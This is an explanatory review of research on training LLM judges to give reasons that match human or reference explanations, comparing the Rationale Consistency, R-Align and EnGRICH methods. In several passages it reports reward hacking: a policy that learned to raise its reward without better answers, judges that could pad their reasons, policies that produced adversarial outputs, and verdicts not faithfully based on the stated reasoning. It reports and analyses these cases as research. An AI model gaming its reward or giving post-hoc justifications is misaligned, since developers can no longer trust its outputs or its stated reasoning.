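Average precision measures how many human reasons the judge finds and how early in its list they appear. At each position where the judge's reason matches a human one, precision is the share of its reasons so far that match. Average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of human reasons.

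Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists five of its own, three of which match. If the matches are in positions 1, 3 and 5, then

average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.57

If they are in positions 3, 4 and 5, then

average precision = (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.36

The judge found three reasons in both cases, but it earns more when it lists one of them first. As in RightDiff, a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns 0.

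A judge may be able to raise this reward by padding its list of reasons, as RM-NLHF's judge did when its developers rewarded recall alone, because extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward and training doesn't limit the list to five. One-to-one matching stops a judge from getting credit for the same reason twice, but not from listing many different ones. The published examples show no sign of this problem, since the trained judge's lists have only five entries.

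### How reasons decay when only the verdict counts

The researchers compared this judge with one that they trained in the same way but rewarded only for correct verdicts. The table shows their Rationale Consistency:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 comparisons | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

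Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons worse than they were before training. Both judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout, so a developer tracking only that reward would not have noticed that their reasons differed.

DeepSeek-R1 also checked each reason for seven flaws, such as discussing only style or making an unverifiable claim. The largest change was in one-sided praise, where the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other. This flaw rose from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97% under outcome-only training, and fell to 0.05% when the reward included reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the outcome-only judge often picks a winner and then praises it, and that it stops checking carefully because easier cues earn almost the same reward.

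The fall to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks because the human lists contain only faults, so a judge's praise will rarely match anything on them. Training on these lists would push the judge to name faults even if its praise were accurate.

An example about a video-game character shows how this affects the score. The human list gives three faults in answer B, which are a wrong name for the setting, inconsistent list formatting and a missing "Unique Abilities" section. The outcome-only judge scored 0, even though it correctly identified a misspelling of the character's name in B that isn't on the list. It also credited A with having all the required sections, which is close to the complaint that B lacks one. The judge trained on reasons named all three listed faults and was clearly more useful, but a score of 0 makes the outcome-only judge look worse than it was.

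Consistency rose by 0.12 on HelpSteer3 comparisons but by only 0.014 on creative writing, a new field with new annotators. There, rewarding reasons mostly prevented the decay that outcome-only training caused, and taught the judge little about which reasons people would give. The HelpSteer3 gain may be somewhat inflated, because the paper says that the training lists cover all of HelpSteer3 and doesn't mention holding out the test comparisons.

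### Better verdicts and a better policy

The trained judges also gave more accurate verdicts on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a test that concentrates on difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
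| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These gains of 2 to 9 points are larger than the 1.9 points the critique reward added in RM-NLHF, although the base models and tests differ. Accuracy on code improved in all four comparisons. The larger judge's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2% on JudgeBench's coding questions. This fits the researchers' view that a judge has to check code more carefully if it must name the actual fault.

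To see whether a better judge produces a better policy, the researchers used the two larger judges to train copies of the same policy for 90 steps. They tested the results on Arena-Hard v2, a set of demanding requests:

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.61% (11.0–13.9) | 41.12% (38.8–43.3) |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.10% (17.5–20.9) | 62.00% (60.3–63.6) |
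| Trained with the judge rewarded for reasons | 21.22% (19.6–23.4) | 69.08% (67.5–71.0) |

The ranges are confidence intervals. They overlap for the two trained policies on hard prompts, so the 2-point lead there is uncertain. The 7-point lead on creative writing is much clearer. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute it to requests with word limits or required elements, which a judge can easily overlook if it only has to pick a winner. The advert example makes this plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also don't report repeating the training, which might have produced somewhat different policies each time.

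### Whether the verdict depends on the reasons

A judge can list the right reasons but reach its verdict another way. It might choose answer B because B has emoji, then say that answer A left out the product name because training has rewarded such reasons. It would get the same consistency score as a judge that chose B because of the missing name.

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that reads only the text can't tell faithful reasoning from a justification invented afterwards. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same objection to checklists, which verify "what is stated, not why it was stated". Even when a model explicitly mentions a hint, that is weak evidence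 that it relied on the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the model may repeat the hint while relying on independent reasoning, or bring it up to reject it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues want a judge's reasons to lead logically to its verdict, but their reward only checks that both are right. Two of their results show that a judge can give a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasons. When they rewarded reasons alone, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. The reasons got worse when they rewarded only verdicts, yet the verdicts kept earning nearly the same reward, so the judge could evidently choose correctly without the human reasons.

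The better scores on JudgeBench are some evidence that the judge does use its improved reasons to reach its verdicts. But learning to name faults may instead have improved the judge's internal assessment of the answers, with the written list as a by-product. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes with it.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open models pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, with irrelevant labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older program. They then swapped the labels without changing the text. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed a great deal, and two of the models often shifted their wording towards what the label implied. The reported size of the change, 0.75 to 0.81, is hard to interpret. Under the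 paper's formula, it would mean that explanations of the same two summaries had nearly opposite meanings before and after the swap, so the number may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

The same study suggests that having a judge reason before it decides isn't enough. Ordinary judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time after seeing swapped labels and then the true ones. Judges that first went through a set of criteria changed theirs almost as often. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judge had to write notes with quotations, could not edit them afterwards, and had to base its scores only on those notes. These judges were more stable partly because they declared more ties, which is reasonable for two paraphrases. The Qwen judge also lists its reasons first, but it doesn't have to use them.

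Another approach is to stop a model at successive points in its reasoning and measure how likely it already is to give its final answer. If the probability hardly differs from the one after the full reasoning, the answer was in effect settled before the reasoning began. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended close to zero on 18. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

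*RFEval* (2026) tests models by inserting altered reasoning into their output. It likewise found that reinforcement learning with current rewards can make reasoning less faithful, and that accuracy is not a reliable guide to faithfulness. Both studies tested models that solve problems rather than judges, but their results make it risky to assume that a judge with accurate verdicts relies on the reasons it gives.

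Developers could reward a model for depending on its reasoning, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Yu and colleagues added their measure of causal importance to the reward, and the model came to rely more on its reasoning without losing accuracy. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a similar reward had no measurable benefit. One explanation is that a model can earn the reward by depending on whether reasoning is present, regardless of what it says. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between different rewards, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a reward works.

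The most direct test for a judge is to edit the answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this with reward models by adding a feature to the lower-scoring answer or removing it from the higher-scoring one, then having the model score the result. In the advert example, researchers could add the name Tips to answer A, shorten its adverts and run the judge again. The judge might still reasonably prefer B because of A's hashtags, so one unchanged verdict would be inconclusive. But if, over many comparisons, fixing the faults the judge names rarely changes its preference, those faults probably didn't decide its verdicts.

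## R-Align: reference explanations written by a model

Two judges can do equally well on the standard tests and still train very different policies. Lai and colleagues, at the AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, described such a case in February 2026. One judge was RRM-32B, which another team had trained by rewarding correct verdicts. The other was Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model. Their verdicts were about equally accurate on three sets of comparisons:

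| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |

The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned more and more reward from their judges. On separate tests of mathematics, science, code and general requests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B had learned to earn more reward without giving better answers, and its average score collapsed.

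Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for bad reasons. To test this, they needed a good explanation of every verdict, but two of the three datasets contain only verdicts, so they had Gemini 3 Pro write the missing explanations. They then used the same approach to train new judges, a method they call R-Align.

### Accuracy, spurious correctness and fidelity

The study uses three measures:

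- Label accuracy is the share of all comparisons in which the judge gives the right verdict.
- Spurious correctness is the share of those right verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference explanation.
- The fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which the verdict is right and the reasons match.

It follows that

fidelity score = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gives the right verdict 74.1% of the time, but for 40.0% of those verdicts its reasons don't match the reference explanation. Its fidelity score is therefore 74.1% × 0.60 = 44.5%. RRM-32B is slightly more accurate, at 74.7%, but its reasons don't match for 59.0% of its right verdicts, so its fidelity score is only 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6%. The gap is similar on the other two datasets.

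### Explaining a verdict that is already known

For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini receives the request, both answers and the correct verdict. It is instructed to explain why the winning answer is better, not to decide which one wins. It should first look for important differences, such as factual errors or ignored instructions. If it finds none, it should explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the verdict.

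For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the annotators' comments into one explanation. It has to treat their findings as true. When annotators disagree, it should give more weight to an objective error than to a matter of taste. These references are therefore edited human explanations, while Gemini wrote the others itself.

Lai and colleagues also had Gemini prepare references for all their training data, which combines HelpSteer3 with comparisons from general, coding and mathematics datasets. Unlike RM-NLHF, R-Align therefore has a written reference for every training comparison.

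The drawback is that Gemini must defend every verdict it receives, even mistaken ones. When it judged PPE-Preference without being told the answers, it agreed with the recorded verdict only 62.7% of the time, so for more than a third of these comparisons it wrote a case for an answer it would not have chosen. The recorded verdict may often be right, but an explanation written to fit it doesn't show whether it is. The researchers used PPE-Preference only for testing, but Gemini would also defend any mistaken verdicts in the training data.

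### The meta-judge and the all-or-nothing reward

The meta-judge compares a judge's critique with the reference in three steps:

1. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or a safety problem, and ignores generic remarks.
2. It checks whether the critique explicitly identifies those factors.
3. It accepts or rejects the critique. Different wording is fine, but the meta-judge should reject a critique that misses a key error, invents a fault or stays vague.

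If the reference explanation cites a calculation error and the critique cites tone, the meta-judge rejects the critique even though both rank the same answer higher.

During training, the judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and the meta-judge accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier coat example, only the output with the correct diagnosis would get 1. The output that chose £100 for its neat layout would get 0, the same as the two wrong verdicts, whereas RM-NLHF would give it 1. Unlike the Rationale Consistency reward, R-Align gives no partial credit, so a judge that finds part of the decisive argument can get the same 0 as one that guessed.

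Using Gemini as the meta-judge throughout training would have cost too much, so Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It agreed with Gemini more closely than the other three open models they tried, with F1 scores of 83.5 on HelpSteer3, 84.3 on PPE-Preference and 90.7 on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 score is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini accepted about 80% of Qwen3-14B's critiques on that benchmark, and a meta-judge that accepted every critique would score about 89 at that acceptance rate.

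Matching two explanations seems easier than writing a good one. When GPT-OSS-120B acted as a judge on HelpSteer3, 37.9% of its own correct verdicts were spurious.

### Better reasons, similar verdicts

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges, each once with the R-Align reward and once with a reward for correct verdicts only. They kept the data and other settings the same.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, RewardBench 2 | Fidelity, PPE-Preference |
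|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 62.4% | 34.1% |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 66.1% | 33.5% |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 70.3% | 41.4% |
| 14B, before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 70.2% | 41.1% |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 78.5% | 48.1% |

R-Align produced the highest fidelity score at both sizes on all three datasets. The smaller R-Align judge also beat the larger verdict-only judge on each dataset. Outcome-only training made the larger judge's reasons worse but had little effect on the smaller judge's. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline with human reasons.

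Verdict accuracy changed much less. The R-Align judges scored within one percentage point of the verdict-only judges in five of six comparisons. The exception was the larger judge on RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose from 88.1% to 92.0%.

Some of the rise in fidelity is expected, because Gemini prepared the references for both training and testing. A judge could score higher by learning which kinds of reasons tend to be decisive in Gemini's references. The policies provide a more independent test.

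### Policies that improved on average but not on everything

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B on requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each request, the judge compared Qwen3-8B's answer with one by another model, STEP3-VL-10B. Qwen3-8B received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the other model's also received −1, which limited how far Qwen3-8B could exploit any preference for longer answers.

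| Test | Before training | 8B judge, verdicts only | 8B judge, R-Align | 14B judge, verdicts only | 14B judge, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
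| IFBench (precise instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (general requests) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (general requests) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Replacing the verdict-only judge with an R-Align judge raised the policy's average score from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller judges and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger ones. But the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge scored more than three points lower on following precise instructions and on long conversations. With the larger R-Align judge, the programming score was 0.7 points lower.

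The table also shows that the best policy, trained with the larger R-Align judge, scored slightly below the original model on all five tests of mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions. Its average was higher only because it improved on general requests and long conversations. Outside those two areas, R-Align mostly reduced the losses that verdict-only training caused.

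Language models grade the answers on WildBench and Arena-Hard, so high scores there call for some caution. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard. A policy trained with an R-Align judge could have learned to do something similar.

On the mathematics, science and programming tests, which have objective answers, the R-Align policies beat the verdict-only ones in seven of eight comparisons. This is better evidence that the judges' improved reasons led to better policies. However, several of the differences are small, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated training runs.

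A judge's accuracy could be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it would perform. Verdict-only training raised the smaller judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with that improved judge averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the original judge.

### A correlation from seven judges

Lai and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measure of a judge and the average score of the policy trained with that judge. A correlation of 1 would mean that the average score rises in a straight line as the measure rises.

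| Measure of the judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity score | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |

These correlations appear to be based on only seven judges: RRM-32B, the two untrained Qwen judges and the four trained ones. Six of the seven are versions of two models, so they are far from independent.

RRM-32B has a large effect on the result, because its accuracy was ordinary but the policy trained with it was very poor. Without it, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, a much smaller gap. A useful measure should arguably identify judges that ruin a policy, and accuracy failed to identify this one. But one case can't establish how reliably fidelity would identify others.

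The correlation also has an exception within the six. Verdict-only training lowered the larger judge's fidelity on all three datasets, but the policy trained with that judge averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge.

The correlation also does not prove that bad reasons caused the collapse. RRM-32B differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training, and may have had some other weakness that the policy exploited. The two direct comparisons between R-Align and verdict-only judges are better evidence of a cause, because the judges in each pair differ only in their reward.

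### When several explanations are valid

As in RM-NLHF, a judge can lose reward for giving a good reason that the reference doesn't mention. In the advert example from the previous section, one answer left out the product's name and broke the character limit. If the reference treated the missing name as decisive, a judge that pointed only to the broken limit would earn no reward under R-Align. Training would then teach the judge to match Gemini's choice between two valid complaints.

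Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several valid routes to the same verdict, but think this matters little in practice because strong models rarely have a high rate of spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If capable models from different companies keep arriving at the same reasons as the reference, those reasons are probably fairly objective.

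The agreement is real evidence, especially for comparisons decided by a plain error. But strong models may also agree because they learned from similar data and have similar tastes. If so, a person with a different valid reason would still fail. The agreement also isn't universal. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave right verdicts about as often as GPT-5, but its rate of spurious correctness was 24.9%, or 29.5% when it reasoned at length first. The paper doesn't examine whether the rejected reasons were wrong or just different.

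Agreement also depends on how researchers score it. When Wang, Wang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons with the original human critiques in HelpSteer3, its reasons failed the comparison for 26.1% of its correct verdicts, about twice the rate in R-Align. Their score penalises additional arguments, which may explain some of the difference. Gemini's merged explanations may also be closer than the annotators' own comments to what another model would write.

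### Gemini as author and grader

For the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and judged which critiques matched them. It also scored best, with only 5.6% of its correct verdicts spurious on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. A model asked twice about the same comparison will often give the same reason both times, so these figures partly measure Gemini's self-consistency.

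To address doubts about the grading, Lai and colleagues had people compare 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques with the references. Gemini's decisions matched the human decisions with an F1 score of 0.90, whereas accepting every critique would have scored roughly 0.75. None of the critiques were Gemini's, so the check can't show whether Gemini favours its own. The annotators also took the references as given, so they didn't test whether Gemini had explained the verdicts correctly.

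Gemini's high rank probably isn't just due to favouritism, since Gemini 3 Pro was also among the strongest models when Wang, Liu and colleagues used human reasons and a Qwen meta-judge. But even the best models scored only around 0.4 in that test. That score counts every reason on a list, whereas R-Align counts only the decisive ones, so both results can be right. Still, given those low scores, a rate of 1.6% doesn't imply near-perfect agreement with people.

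The objection matters most for rankings of leading models and less for the comparison between R-Align and verdict-only judges, because all of these judges are built on Qwen. The tests of the policies don't use Gemini's references.

### Human-written or model-written explanations

R-Align provides good evidence that training with these references works better than training with verdicts alone, but it doesn't establish whether they work as well as human explanations. The training data mixes references that Gemini wrote from the verdict with ones it assembled from people's comments, and the researchers didn't test the two kinds separately. They write that all the references would ideally come from detailed human annotations.

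Human reasons may be harder for models to anticipate than model-written ones. GPT-5 with reasoning had a spurious correctness rate of 6.9% on PPE-Preference, where Gemini wrote the references itself, and 11.7% on HelpSteer3, where Gemini worked from human comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning also had higher rates on HelpSteer3. But the two datasets contain different requests and answers, which could also explain the difference.

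The nearest evidence from another team supports model-written reasoning as a training signal. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a synthetic experiment in which a strong model served as the gold standard, and a smaller judge needed access to that model's reasoning during training to become effective. But that model was explaining its own judgments. In R-Align, Gemini has to explain verdicts that mostly came from elsewhere, and can only infer why somebody preferred an answer.

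No study from 2026 appears to have compared the two sources directly. Li and colleagues reran RM-NLHF and the Rationale Consistency method under the same conditions, but they did not rerun R-Align. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a judge from Qwen3-14B, using human reasons, but their training data and accuracy benchmarks were different.

HelpSteer3 would allow a fair comparison between human and model-written explanations. Researchers could train one judge against the human comments and another against explanations that Gemini wrote from the verdicts alone, keeping the preference comparisons, the meta-judge and the reward the same. They could then train a policy with each judge and have people who had seen neither set of explanations compare the policies' answers.

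## EnGRICH: spreading 12,000 human critiques over 60,000 comparisons

Most preference datasets contain verdicts without reasons. RM-NLHF addresses this with a model that predicts the critique reward, and R-Align does so with explanations written by Gemini. EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent released in October 2026, trains a model to write a short checklist for each comparison. The model learns what to include from 12,000 comparisons with human reasons, then writes checklists for 48,000 more that have only verdicts.

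The same study reran RM-NLHF and the Rationale Consistency reward on two new base models, and neither method clearly beat outcome-only training. That makes the rerun as important as the new method.

### Rubrics learned from human reasons

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, and the other comparisons cover general requests, mathematics, code, safety, precise instructions and writing. Qwen3.7-Max, a large Alibaba model, turns each set of human reasons into a rubric listing the points a good critique of those two answers should make.

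A rubric generator then learns to write rubrics from the request and the two answers, without the human text or the verdict. Under its instructions, it must write one to five points, each making a specific, checkable claim about one answer. No point may name an overall winner. For the coat question, one point might be "the £96 answer takes 20% of the sale price".

A third model, the verifier, acts as the meta-judge. It compares the judge's critique with the rubric and gives each point one of three marks:

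- Matched: the critique makes the whole point correctly.
- Missing: the critique leaves the point out or covers only part of it.
- Incorrect: the critique contradicts the point.

If the critique covers only flaws in the layout of the £96 answer, the point about the sale price is missing. If it praises that answer for applying the discount to the right price, the point is incorrect.

The judge, the rubric generator and the verifier are copies of one base model, each with its own small set of trained weights. Qwen3.7-Max prepares the rubrics and sample marks in advance, so the main training run needs no outside model. RM-NLHF, by contrast, has to call GPT-5 mini throughout training.

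### Keypoint-F1

The marks give a score that Li and colleagues call Keypoint-F1:

precision = matched / (matched + incorrect)

recall = matched / all points

Keypoint-F1 = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Suppose a rubric has five points, and a critique matches three, misses one and gets one wrong. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and Keypoint-F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. If the critique had left out the point it got wrong, the score would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so getting a point wrong lowers the score more than omitting it.

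The score ignores anything in the critique that the rubric doesn't cover, so a judge isn't penalized for naming a real fault missing from the rubric, whereas RM-NLHF could deny it the bonus for the same remark. Invented faults outside the rubric also go unpenalized. The trained judge's critiques were about as long as the other judges', so it doesn't seem to have exploited this by making many more claims.

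The judge's reward follows the RM-NLHF scheme, including its outcome gate, but the bonus for a right verdict is 0.5 × Keypoint-F1, so it grows with the score instead of being added in full once the score passes a threshold. With a right verdict, the critique in the example would earn 1 + 0.33 = 1.33.

### A second attempt when every verdict is wrong

The judge produces eight outputs for each comparison. If all eight have the wrong verdict, every reward is 0 and GRPO provides no training signal. These comparisons are the hardest for the judge, so Li and colleagues use the verifier's marks to give it another chance to learn from them.

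The judge gets back the critique from one of the eight outputs, chosen at random, with the verdict removed and the rubric and marks attached. It then writes a new critique and a new verdict. The prompt includes neither the right verdict nor any statement that the first one was wrong. Because there are only two options, a judge given either piece of information could switch its choice without improving its reasons.

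If the new verdict is right, the new output replaces the old one. With a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67, its reward is 1.33 and the other seven rewards are 0. The new output gets an advantage of about +1.17, and each of the others gets −0.17. Training treats the new output as if the judge had written it without the rubric, because the finished judge won't have one.

The new verdict may still be a lucky guess. Li and colleagues accept the new output if its format and verdict are right, even if its critique scores no better than before. They acknowledge that a right verdict doesn't prove the evidence has improved.

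The training formula also limits how strongly the judge learns from text it wrote with help. With the published settings, training pushes the judge towards the new output about a twelfth as strongly as towards an ordinary output with the same advantage, but pushes it away from the seven failed judgments at full strength. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making those failures less likely.

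### Learning rubrics from verdicts

The rubric generator keeps learning while the judge trains. For each comparison it writes several rubrics, and the verifier uses each one to score the judge's eight original critiques. A rubric gets a higher reward if the scores rank the critiques correctly.

On the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, critiques with correct verdicts should rank above those with wrong ones. Critiques with the same verdict are then ranked by how well they score against a rubric made from the human critique. On the other 48,000 comparisons, only the correctness of the verdict should affect the ranking.

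For each pair of critiques, the rubric's reward is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the better critique wins, calculated from their Keypoint-F1 scores. If a rubric gives 0.8 to a critique with the right verdict and 0.4 to one with the wrong verdict, its reward for that pair is −0.51. If the scores are swapped, its reward is −0.91.

This lets the rubric generator adapt to subjects that HelpSteer3 covers poorly, but it brings back some of the weakness of outcome-only training. If judges that choose the £100 answer also tend to mention its neat layout, a rubric that includes layout will rank the critiques correctly and earn reward, even though layout has nothing to do with why the other answer is wrong. Continued training on human reasons works against this, but Li and colleagues don't claim that it rules out such shortcuts.

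### Results on seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Six of the seven tests also appear in the RM-NLHF paper, and the seventh is RM-Bench. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven:

| Judge | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitation of human critiques | 61.41% | 65.20% |
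| Outcome-only training | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Rationale Consistency reward | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

EnGRICH beat outcome-only training by 3.3 points with Qwen and 2.9 with Gemma, and it scored highest of these methods on every test. Its lead over outcome-only training was 1.9 points on the HelpSteer3 comparisons and larger on most of the other tests, so the models seem to have learned more than the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators.

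UniRRM-14B, a larger public judge, averaged 71.15%, higher than either EnGRICH judge, but it was trained on different data, so the comparison is a poor test of the method.

### The earlier methods under equal conditions

The original papers reported gains of about 2 points for RM-NLHF and 2 to 9 points for the Rationale Consistency reward. In the rerun, RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points over outcome-only training with Qwen and lost 0.2 with Gemma. The Rationale Consistency reward lost 0.1 with Qwen and 0.8 with Gemma. It also did not beat outcome-only training on RM-Bench, where it had originally gained 2 to 3 points.

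Most of these differences are too small to interpret. By a rough estimate, the limited number of test questions alone could shift an average by about half a point, and repeated training runs would probably vary too. The rerun shows that the earlier methods' benefit can disappear when conditions change, but it doesn't show that the methods do harm.

The conditions changed a great deal for RM-NLHF. This table compares the rerun with the original experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues:

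| | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 32B | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B |
| Comparisons | 164,062 | 60,000 |
| Comparisons with human reasons | 36,255 | 12,000 |
| Training | 1,200 steps of 256 comparisons | About 935 steps of 64 comparisons |
| Longest output | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

The original judge trained on about five times as many comparisons as the rerun, counting repeats. It also started from a model that reasons at length before it answers, whereas Li and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. In an early experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the advantage of human critiques became stable only after about 70 steps, or about 18,000 comparisons at 256 a step. The rerun went well past that point, so its shorter training probably isn't the whole explanation.

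The amount of data is the main problem for the Rationale Consistency reward. The method needs human reasons for every comparison, so Li and colleagues trained it on only 12,000 comparisons, while the outcome-only judge had all 60,000. With Qwen, the method nearly matched that judge using a fifth of the data. The study doesn't include an outcome-only judge trained on the same 12,000 comparisons, so it doesn't repeat the test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, in which only the reward differed.

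The original versions of both methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the rerun doesn't. Suppose all the verdicts in a group are right and half of the critiques earn a bonus of 0.5. The original formula gives advantages of +1 and −1, but the rerun gives only +0.25 and −0.25. When half of the verdicts are wrong and no critique earns a bonus, the rerun gives +0.5 and −0.5. The judge in the rerun therefore learns less from differences between critiques than from differences between verdicts.

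EnGRICH uses the same formula and still did well, so the change doesn't make critique rewards useless. But Li and colleagues presumably chose these settings with their own method in mind, and the earlier methods might have done better with settings chosen for them. An independent team would be better placed to run this comparison. For now, the rerun is the only direct comparison of the three methods, and it gives good reason to doubt that a reward will improve verdicts just because it is based on human reasons.

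### Imitation against reward

Li and colleagues also tested the simplest use of human critiques, which is to fine-tune each base model to reproduce the human reasons and verdicts from the 12,000 comparisons, as Saunders and colleagues did with their critique model in 2022.

The average fell from 62.91% to 61.41% with Qwen but rose from 63.10% to 65.20% with Gemma. Much of the difference comes from RewardBench 2, where imitation lowered Qwen's score from 52.3% to 46.2% and raised Gemma's from 44.1% to 52.9%. Both judges got worse on LitBench, a test of preferences between stories.

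HelpSteer3's reasons are only a sentence or two long, so a judge that copies them may stop writing analysis that would have helped it decide. That would hurt most where the base model's own analysis was already better than an annotator's short note. The study didn't test this explanation.

Imitation did worse than outcome-only training on both models, but the outcome-only judge had five times as many comparisons. The judge trained with the Rationale Consistency reward is a closer match to the imitation judge because it used the same 12,000 comparisons and human texts. It beat imitation by 4.5 points with Qwen and 1.4 with Gemma. But the reward also depends on the verdict, which may explain some of the advantage, so this doesn't prove that human reasons work better as a standard than as examples to copy.

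### Which parts of EnGRICH matter

To find out where the improvement comes from, Li and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The averages of the seven published scores are:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |
| No second attempts | 68.26% | 69.29% |
| Critique reward and second attempts only where human reasons exist | 67.19% | 67.36% |
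| No critique reward | 66.94% | 68.15% |
| Rubric generator frozen after learning from human reasons | 66.24% | 66.68% |

Freezing the rubric generator causes the largest loss in accuracy. When the generator is frozen after learning from human reasons, the judge is about as accurate as RM-NLHF with Qwen, and less accurate than a judge trained only on outcomes with Gemma. The human reasons therefore aren't enough without the later training, which mostly uses comparisons that have only verdicts. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the generator would do as well if it kept learning from the human reasons alone.

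Limiting the critique reward and second attempts to the 12,000 comparisons with human reasons lowers scores by 2 to 3 points. The resulting mixture of rewards beat outcome-only training with Qwen and almost equalled it with Gemma, whereas a similar mixture did worse than outcome-only training in the RM-NLHF experiments.

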